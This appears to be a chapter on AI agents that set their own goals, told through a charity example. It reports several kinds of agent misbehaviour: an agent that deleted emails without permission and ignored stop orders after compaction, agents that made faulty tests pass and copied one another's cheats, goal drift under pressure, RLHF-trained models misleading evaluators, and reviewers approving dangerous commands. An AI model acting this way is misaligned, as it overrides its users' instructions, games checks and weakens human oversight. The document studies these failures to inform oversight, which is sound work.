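Even in mathematics, a proof-checking program checks only that the proof is correct, not whether the theorem was worth proving. A model that chooses its own goal has to judge from the start whether that goal is worth pursuing.

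### Checking whether the world is better

To find out whether its loneliness project works, the charity worker's agent would need to know how lonely people would have been without the calls, which nobody can observe directly. The usual solution is to choose at random who gets calls and compare them with people who don't. If the calls reduce loneliness by a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest but worthwhile effect, the agent would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The volunteers can hold 20 half-hour conversations a week, so speaking just once to everyone chosen for calls would take 20 weeks.

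That trial would still answer only a narrow question. People might say they feel less lonely because they don't want to disappoint a friendly caller. The benefit might fade after a year, or the calls might replace visits from a neighbour. The trial also can't show whether the $2,000 would have done more good elsewhere, and no trial can settle how to compare a lonely person's relief with a hen's. These doubts are harder to resolve than doubts about a proof, which a mathematician can run through the checker again the same afternoon.

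Some good causes are easier to check than others. Researchers have already run large trials of malaria prevention, so an agent that funds it can rely on their evidence instead of producing its own. This ease of checking favours well-studied goals, but an agent that pursued only those would lose some of the benefit of looking for causes that people have overlooked.

### A second opinion from the same model

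When nobody can check the outcome, it is tempting to ask for more opinions. The charity worker might have the model score a proposal four times in separate chats and take the average. As noted earlier, this cuts an error variance of 4 to 1 only if the errors are independent. Suppose instead that three quarters of the variance comes from mistakes that every copy of the model makes. Averaging then reduces only the remaining quarter:

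Shared part: 3, unchanged

Independent part: 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

The average still has an error variance of 3.25, and it never falls below 3 however many copies the worker asks. In the earlier example of choosing from 100 proposals, the winner would be worth about 1.2, compared with 1.1 after a single opinion and 1.8 if the errors were independent. The four scores would also agree fairly well, which could easily make the worker overconfident. Similarly, Si and colleagues point out that automatic reviewers may be more consistent than people and still rely on misleading features of the text.

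Nobody knows the shared fraction for charitable proposals, and three quarters is only an illustration. Asking a model from another company should reduce it, and Szeider's agents rated the same histories very differently. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, nearly all the same weaknesses appeared, including experiments too small to support the conclusions.

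A second copy is more useful when it can check something other than the proposal. In the same study, the researchers found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented results. They had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught all five. Similarly, a second copy that opens the charity's call log can notice that the average call lasted under two minutes. If it reads only the proposal, it will probably find the plan as convincing as the first copy did.

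## How goals change over repeated rounds

The charity worker's agent might set out to reduce loneliness and, ten rounds later, be writing a handbook for volunteers. The handbook could be a mistake, or it could be the most useful project the agent has thought of. Goal drift means a departure from the original goal over time that nobody decided on, so an observer can't tell from the new project alone whether the agent has drifted and has to find out how the change came about.

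### Forgotten, displaced or revised

Apart from what it learned in training, a language model has only the information in its prompt, so an agent loses a goal when the goal drops out of that text. Once the agent's notes keep the target "reach 1,000 calls" but leave out loneliness, the original goal can't guide what the agent does next. Poor notes also made Nachkov's agent repeat finished tasks.

Sometimes an agent still has the goal in its notes and can even recite it, but something more immediate now guides its actions. This might be a complaint in the morning's email, a count that updates every minute, or the agent's own long record of doing something else.

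An agent can also have a good reason to revise its goal. If most of the people it phones would rather have a lift to the lunch club, switching from calls to lifts serves the broad aim better, and the agent couldn't switch if it had to keep the goal it wrote in the first round.

The simplest way to tell these explanations apart is to remind the agent of its original goal. An agent that had forgotten the goal should return to it. If something displaced the goal, a reminder will change little, but dealing with the complaint or hiding the count should help. An agent that had a good reason to change its goal can point to something it learned before the change, preferably from a source other than its own notes.

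The agent's explanation isn't enough to show why it switched, since a model can write a plausible reason for almost anything. But an observer can restart a copy of the agent from the same notes with the finding reversed, so that people said they preferred calls. If the copy still switches to lifts, people's answers weren't the reason for the switch.

### The chance of lasting 100 rounds

Suppose the agent begins each round from a summary it wrote at the end of the previous one. Each new summary keeps the aim with probability *r*, and nothing restores the aim once a summary has left it out. The chance that the aim survives *n* rounds is then *r*ⁿ. If *r* is 0.99, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is

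0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the aim has a 99% chance of surviving each round (*r* = 0.99), it is more likely than not to be gone after 69 rounds. For a 90% chance of lasting 100 rounds, *r* would have to be about 0.999.

If the agent rereads the original text every round, copying errors don't accumulate. It might still misread the text 1% of the time, but each mistake would last only one round. Over 100 rounds, it would pursue the wrong aim for an average of one round, compared with about 37 if it relied on copies of copies.

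Rereading the goal doesn't help when the agent knows it but pursues something else. It also helps less with a goal as vague as "make the world better", which the agent could interpret differently each time. If the agent had a good reason to change a more specific goal, rereading the old one could undo the improvement.

### What agents lose when they compress their memory

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long-running agent has nearly filled this window, the software usually has the model write a summary, discards everything but the summary and continues from there, a process developers call compaction.

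Summer Yue's AI agent lost an instruction this way in February 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes Yue as Meta's AI alignment director. She was using OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent. According to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost the instruction in the process. It began deleting emails and carried on even though she told it to stop three times in about two minutes, so she had to run to her computer to end it. The loss of the original instruction does not explain why the agent ignored the three new ones.

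In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, prompted only to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary included the instruction (8%) and 28 of the 75 where it didn't (37%).

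They also tried the reminder test, in which the user repeated the instruction after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so forgetting seems to account for more than half of the problem. In the other 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails despite the reminder. This may be because a summary can change the task as well as shorten it. In a session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam.

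*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how losses build up. Agents had to recreate a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the software had asked for a summary that kept the user's constraints. If every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first, less than 3% would have remained by the tenth, but about 36% did. The survival formula was too pessimistic here, probably because the models differed so much. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out 0.51 rules on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.73.

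In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent asked to make 1,000 phone calls, but not at dinner time, would probably keep the target through many summaries but might lose the restriction in the first. It might also lose the reason for the calls, because it can keep phoning without it.

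A supervisor might not notice from the results that compaction has removed rules. For the two models with the longest context windows that gave usable results, more frequent compaction made little difference to scores. Salle and colleagues also found that cheating, when it happened, began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started.

Ordinary summaries retained only 17% of standing instructions on average. Wang and colleagues address this by keeping the instructions in a separate list and attaching it to every summary. This raised retention to more than 90%, and models followed the instructions in over 93% of tests.

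### Pressure in a simulated investment fund

A goal that stays in the prompt can still lose its influence. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made an agent the portfolio manager of a fictional investment fund. Its assigned goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent could buy and sell shares. News stories and emails from stakeholders pushed it towards the other goal, but none included an instruction to switch.

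To measure drift, they compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

*D* = *φ*(baseline) − *φ*(test),

where *φ* is the share of the available money that the agent put into companies that suited its assigned goal. If that share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. They counted negative scores as zero.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models tested had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 quarters if the goal was profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was cutting emissions. More capable models sometimes drifted more. With the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9, while their smaller versions scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. The messages that were best at causing drift appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, so an agent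 could drift for reasons that sounded good.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions, much as a charity's agent might raise money for months before spending it. The prompt in this version always stressed the main goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never drifted from it, even in runs of more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. In general, agents were worse at selling old holdings than at choosing what to buy. A charity's agent might similarly start no new phone projects but never close the old ones.

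Arike and colleagues also asked the agents to name their goal at the end. When the agents had faced both pressure and a temporary goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. Asking an agent to name its goal can therefore catch some drift with little effort.

Arike and colleagues then tested two possible causes of the drift. The first was that the goal had got too far back in the text. When they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most drift scores were much lower, which suggests that distance alone doesn't explain most of the drift. The second was pattern-matching, the tendency to continue whatever behaviour already fills the context. When they replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, agents strayed further from the goal the more random strings they had seen, and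 the models that had drifted most before tended to be the most affected. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive. If pattern-matching does cause drift, a year of logged phone calls would make an agent more likely to plan phone calls, even with the original goal at the top of every prompt.

### Newer models can inherit drift

Newer models do much better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents the profit goal and 30 quarters of pressure to cut emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept to their goal apart from minor fluctuations.

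The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. The prompt still contained the assigned goal, along with a long record of an agent ignoring it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Versions that reason before acting resisted better, but those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal without fully pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

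Some of this may have been confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt made clear that the agent had to use its entire budget, including money already invested. But the result matters for long projects, because a charity that replaces its agent with a better model will probably give the new model the old one's notes. The new model could then continue the old one's mistakes, even if it is steady in tests that start from an empty record.

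A model can also keep pursuing an old goal after it is given a new one. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the prompt from profit to emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the reasoning version of Claude usually adopted it. This failure would be as serious as drift for a charity worker trying to correct a bad goal.

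A second simulation shows that an agent can stick to its assigned goal and still do harm. The agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room, and its assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the agent to treat the sickest first. Most newer models resisted these messages, and they recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift more easily than in the trading simulation. By the researchers' measure, this was success, but most people would prefer an agent that objected to the goal.

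### Which values win

The direction of the pressure also matters. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One rule was to export user records without removing personal details. Comments in the code argued for the other value. They also ran each experiment with the two values swapped to see which one the model gave up more easily.

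| Values in conflict | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of data and privacy | Drifted towards privacy | Drifted towards privacy | Drifted towards usefulness |
| Convenience and security | Drifted towards security | Drifted towards security | No clear deliberate drift |
| Efficiency and security | Drifted towards security, in every run by the ninth task | Little drift | Little drift, except in one run |

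GPT-5 mini followed the rule about exporting personal details when there were no comments against it, but broke it almost every time when such comments were present. Forgetting can't explain this, because the rule was in the agent's standing instructions. A second model checked for signs that the agent had broken a rule on purpose, and found that GPT-5 mini's violations in the last pair of values were planned.

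Agents may have had good reason for some of the changes that the researchers count as drift. One comment warned that auditors had classed raw personal data as a critical problem, and a conscientious engineer who read that would stop and ask. The study leaves refusals out of its scores, so an agent gets no credit for stopping to ask. But anyone able to edit the file containing the comments could have invented them. An agent that drops its rule whenever someone mentions security is easy to manipulate. Someone might divert a charity's agent just as easily with an email claiming that its calls were causing harm.

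People assigned the goal in all these trading, hospital and coding experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about goals that a model sets itself. A self-chosen goal probably fits the model's values better, which should make it more stable if the pattern that Saebo and colleagues found holds more widely. But developers train models to follow instructions from people, so a model may be more likely to rewrite a goal from its own notes than one a person assigned. Drift is also harder to measure without an assigned goal, because an agent allowed to choose its goal is normally allowed to change it.

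### Gemini's 58 investigations

In June 2026, one team in the AI Village had a week to beat as many games as possible. According to AI Digest, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat none and spent the whole week investigating what it called a "hostile environment" in a text adventure, reaching cycle 58 of the investigation by the last day. It dismissed the other agents' finished games as a "dangerous distraction" and described its own work as more valuable intelligence.

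The agent remembered the games, since it argued against playing them. It also had a reason for changing its goal, and investigating would have been sensible if someone really had been sabotaging its computer. But it treated everything as confirmation of sabotage. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), another history written by a language model, describes the following Monday, when staff asked all the other agents to help. Gemini searched the web for software to manage a firewall. When the search worked, it concluded that its enemy was filtering by keyword and that it had found a way round the filter.

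After Gemini had spent 58 cycles gathering evidence, the other agents persuaded it to run two ordinary tests that could have either supported or contradicted its theory. It fetched a web page and simulated installing a program, and both worked. Gemini wrote that this "conclusively disproves my network blockade hypothesis" and withdrew the whole theory that afternoon.

Something similar had happened before. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the agent had run for more than 1,427 hours and had published a "Plea for Help from a Trapped AI" the year before, after which staff repaired its computer and talked with it. One agent's history can't show how common such loops are. But it does show that a false belief in an agent's record can shape its goals for weeks, and that someone had to challenge the belief because a reminder of the assigned goal wouldn't have been enough.

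### Models that set their own exercises

Some developers train models in a similar loop, in which the model sets itself exercises, attempts them and learns from the results. This training changes the model's weights, whereas the charity worker's agent changes only its notes. Still, these experiments measure what happens over many rounds when a system sets its own tasks.

In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, one model plays both parts. It writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the correct output. The model then has to predict that output. Other exercises ask it to work out the input or the program instead. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. If a fraction *s* of attempts succeed, the setter's reward is

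1 − *s*, or zero if *s* is 0 or 1.

The setter receives a reward of 0.875 for an exercise that the model solves once in eight attempts, and no reward for one that it always or never solves. The setter therefore learns to write exercises that are hard but possible. This training used no exercises written by people, and it raised two models' average mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

The interpreter keeps the loop grounded because the model can't make it accept a wrong answer. But the interpreter checks only whether answers are correct. Zhao and colleagues report that one version of the model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment".

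R-Zero applies the same idea with two roles, a Challenger and a Solver, that develop from one base model. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the Challenger learns to pose problems at the limit of what the Solver can do, without tasks supplied by people. The survey concludes that this kind of self-play collapses by default if bad tasks get into the training data or the reward no longer reflects reality.

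Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *Survive or Collapse*. They either ran every proposed program and kept only those with a consistent output, or kept all the programs. They rewarded the solver either for correct answers or for agreement among its own 16 attempts. The table shows how accurately the model predicted outputs in Python and in a much simpler language where every program has one clear answer.

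| Were the exercises checked? | Reward for | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| Yes | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| Yes | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| No | Correct answers | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| No | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Checking the exercises mattered more than how the model was rewarded. A model whose exercises were checked improved even when it was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the check, more and more of the Python exercises were programs with no single right output, and rewarding correct answers no longer helped.

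Rewarding agreement without the check caused a different failure. Within about 200 training steps, the model's attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong, so agreement was useless as a label (the answer a system treats as correct). The labels got worse before the test scores did. When Pu and colleagues let through only 5% of the exercises that failed the check, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions held up until they let through far more.

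Repeated rounds of training don't always end in collapse. *MM-Zero* (2026) trained models on visual problems without outside data, and their scores were still rising after five rounds. But work cited in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to a problem-setter that exploits its own reward.

A charity's agent can't check its goals by running them through an interpreter. If it has several copies of itself approve each new goal, the copies could agree more each round while the goals get worse. The nearest equivalent to Pu's check would be to accept only goals whose results someone outside the loop can verify.

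### How cheating spreads between agents

When agents share their work, one agent may copy another's departure from the goal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

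Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents in teams that could see one another's past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and weren't given the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

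Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Their instructions still included the rule, but they followed the accepted cheat instead, probably because it acted as permission and showed a method that worked. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

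The habit carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%, not far above 32%. Starting again from short notes can therefore remove a bad habit as well as a useful instruction, which complicates the advice to preserve as much of an agent's memory as possible.

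Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and none of the work was labelled. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, though, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't always last.

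The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold elsewhere, because in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. About four fifths of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

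Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. When the record showed one cheater and had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once the system had marked one agent's cheating as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheating had no label. If a charity's agents share a log, labelling a two-minute call "completed" could have the same effect, so an objection would be more useful before the other agents see the label.

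## What human review can and cannot catch

Human review catches different mistakes depending on when it happens. A charity worker who reads the goal "Reduce loneliness among people over 75 in this town" before the agent starts can reject it without spending any money, but has almost no evidence about whether it would work. A week later, the worker has some evidence, but the agent has spent the $2,000. Review can also happen between these two points.

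### Reviewing the goal, the target, the plan or the result

| What the person reviews | What the person can see | What the person can't see | What is already lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal: less loneliness among over-75s | Who would benefit and who wouldn't | How the agent will measure success | The options the model dropped, unless it lists them |
| The target: 300 completed calls a week | What the count leaves out | How the agent will raise the count | A little planning time |
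| The plan: 300 calls in ten volunteer hours | How long each call would last, and whom the agent will contact | How people will respond | Some of the time available for a different goal |
| The result: 340 calls in the log | Whether the calls took place, and what people thought of them if anyone asks | How lonely those people would have been without the calls | The money, the volunteers' hours and perhaps some goodwill |

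A person who reads only the goal can reject one that is cruel or irrelevant, but current models seldom propose such goals. The AI Village's benefits screener and first-aid guides would both have passed this check. The worker also can't tell from one goal how else the money could be spent, so they learn more from a shortlist that includes options the model ranked lower. Even a shortlist has limits, since specialists' scores for written proposals in the research-idea studies barely predicted how the projects turned out.

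The target is probably the best thing to review. It is short, it comes before any spending, and a reviewer can test it by asking how someone would reach the highest count with the least effort. If the target is a number of phone calls, the answer is to hang up quickly. Reviewing the target also saves a lot of reading. At one minute per page, checking the roughly 1,360 pages that the animal welfare agent made each weekday would take almost 23 hours, while a reviewer could question page count as a target in a few minutes and would only need to do it once.

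A plan includes details that a target leaves out, such as the two minutes available for each call. But by the time a reviewer sees the plan, they are comparing ways of making phone calls and may no longer be thinking about whether to make them.

Reviewers can tell whether a plan made anyone less lonely only by looking at the result, and by then some of the harm may be permanent. The AI Village's organisers stopped the kindness emails only after recipients had complained, and they couldn't unsend any of them. They later began approving messages to strangers in advance, in effect reviewing the plan instead of the result.

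### What a review is worth

The value of a review depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the reviewer notices. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a simple model of a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to the person, but it isn't sure what *U* is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

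Let *π*(*U*) be the chance that the person allows an action worth *U*. Waiting then beats the better of the robot's other two choices by

Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose a model proposes a goal that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −30 with probability 0.3. The expected values are:

- acting unchecked: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2;
- a perfect reviewer, who stops every bad goal and no good ones: 0.7 × 10 = 7;
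- a reviewer who passes every good goal and half the bad ones: 7 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 30 = 2.5.

If a reviewer passes every good goal and a fraction *f* of the bad ones, the proposal is worth 7 − 9*f*. This is better than acting unchecked as long as the reviewer rejects some of the bad goals. But cancelling the project is worth 0, so going ahead with review is better than cancelling only if *f* is below 7/9, or about 78%. If the reviewer misses four bad goals in five, for example, it is better to cancel.

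Reviewers also reject good goals. If the fraction they reject is *h*, the value becomes 7(1 − *h*) − 9*f*. If the reviewer decides by tossing a coin, the value is 3.5 − 4.5 = −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that when the person's decision has no connection with *U*, waiting for it is never better than choosing the better of acting and switching off.

Each review also takes someone's time. If that time is worth *c*, in the same units as the goal's value, the break-even pass rate falls to (7 − *c*)/9.

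| Share of bad goals passed | Free review | Review costing 1 | Review costing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Half | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 78% | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| All | −2 | −3 | −5 |

The effort of review matters more for small decisions. If the goal were worth only +1 or −3, with the same odds, even a perfect review would add just 0.7, so it would never justify effort valued at 1.

Better proposals also reduce the value of review. If the model's goals are good 90% of the time, acting unchecked is worth 9 − 3 = 6 and perfect review is worth 9. A reviewer who stops every bad goal but also a third of the good ones brings the total back to 6, the same as having no review. As models improve, rejecting good goals becomes a bigger problem than approving bad ones.

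### Why an uncertain agent would wait

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a person always decides correctly, a robot that aims to benefit that person never loses by waiting for their decision. The person will allow the robot's action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot gains by waiting as long as it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain that the action is good. It tends to gain more when it is less certain.

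The result changes when people make mistakes. A robot that is completely certain of *U* has nothing to learn from the person, so if the person might make a mistake, the robot does better by acting without waiting. Sometimes it is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers therefore have to get the robot's uncertainty right, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will accomplish little. In their simulations, encouraging the robot to wait had a greater downside when it had more actions to choose from, and an agent told to make the world better has a vast number.

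They describe human error with the formula

*π*(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* at 10, the person rejects the +10 goal 27% of the time but passes the −30 goal only 5% of the time, and review is worth about 4.7. The formula assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A later analysis, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that it depends on only five statistics.

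The reviewer in the game has a big advantage over someone reading a charity proposal, because the reviewer can tell whether *U* is positive. The person reading the proposal has to guess, often relying on information from the model that wrote it.

### How closely people watch their agents

Reviewing everything an agent does soon becomes impractical. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how the team behind Anthropic's programming agent handles more code than people can read. Once automated reviews covered most changes in depth, the team began looking for the least human review time that wouldn't increase the number of incidents or of changes it had to undo. This works in software because the team can count both. It would be harder for a charity using an agent, because a sent email can't be undone and nobody counts the better projects the charity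 overlooked.

Users of the same agent also review less as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and intervening. That may be a sensible way to supervise, provided the person notices a problem before the agent does something that can't be undone.

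People were less involved in harder tasks. Among actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification. It did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, much like asking the charity worker whether to plan short calls or long ones.

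Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Someone who reviewed only those would check about one action in 125. Claude classified the actions. Nearly half were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. The irreversible share would be much higher for an agent that mostly writes to strangers.

### One dangerous command

People can approve an action without thinking about it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. As Willison explains, they worked on programming tasks with the agent, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, in which software checks each action instead of a person, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

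According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's findings, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The software blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people stopped only six that the software would have allowed. Using both would therefore have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the software caught alone.

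The gap is too large to come entirely from Anthropic making the case for its own product and the testers having less reason to be careful than people protecting their own files. In the earlier example, a reviewer who passed 86% of bad goals would bring the value of a proposal to about −0.8, which is worse than doing nothing.

The same company's data on ordinary use are more encouraging about reviewing plans. The Chinese report says users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve. Some of those rejections were probably requests for small changes, and the figures don't show whether people rejected the right plans. Still, people evidently give plans more thought than permission requests, which they tend to click through. A charity worker will probably review an agent better by reading one plan on Monday than by approving 200 emails during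 the week.

### When the proposal is persuasive

Even a reviewer who reads carefully may depend on the model's own account of its proposal. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, using reinforcement learning with rewards meant to resemble people's judgements. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

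Evaluators approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, although it was hardly more often correct. The table shows how often evaluators approved incorrect work. The last column applies those rates to the off-switch example, assuming that reviewers never reject a good goal.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training | Value of review in the example |
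|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% | Falls from 3.3 to 1.1 |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% | Falls from 2.8 to 0.7 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% | Falls from 4.3 to 2.7 |

The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training than before, so they had not become lazy. The question-answering model had learned to give more consistent arguments and to support wrong answers with convincing but invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' simple tests while failing more thorough ones. Nobody had asked either model to mislead anyone. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often.

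These models are now very old and the evaluators worked quickly, so the result doesn't give a rate for current models. It is best read as a demonstration that approval, like any other measure, is subject to Goodhart's law. This matters for charitable goals because developers have no correct answers to reward there.

Current models can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change British people's views on political issues through text conversations. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

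The advantage seems to come from how much information a model can produce. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A charity worker could therefore ask for half a page and take a day to answer. That would reduce the pressure of a long, fluent case, although a short proposal also leaves out information the worker might need.

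The people who changed their minds weren't necessarily misled, since some may have learned something true. The researchers had also told the systems to persuade people, which an agent proposing a goal might not try to do. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with bad objectives could use the same ability on the people who audit them.

People also follow a model's suggestions without anyone pressing them to. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being had improved no more than the control group's.

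The advice was rarely harmful, so following it was not necessarily a mistake, and people may have overstated how much of it they followed. More worryingly, people followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found no reliable difference between that rate and the rate for low-stakes advice. The formula in the off-switch game assumes that people become more careful when a bad decision would do more harm. If they don't, the estimate of 4.7 for the value of review is too high.

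*Tailored to you* (2026), however, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when its reasons were bad. Rejecting bad reasons protects a reviewer from a weak argument, but not from a false claim backed by a good argument. The worker can better guard against false claims by checking with an independent source, for example by phoning two of the clubs that, according to the model, have agreed to help.

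### Rewarding approval instead of results

Most developers reward an agent for results, which gives it a reason to make the results look good. They could instead reward it for proposing steps that a person thinks are sensible. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they expect an overseer would rate highest after long thought. An agent that pursues a flawed target may have a reason to avoid correction, because correction would lower its score. An approval-directed agent has no such reason unless the overseer would approve of avoiding correction. But it can be only as wise as the overseer's considered opinion, and it has to predict that opinion correctly.

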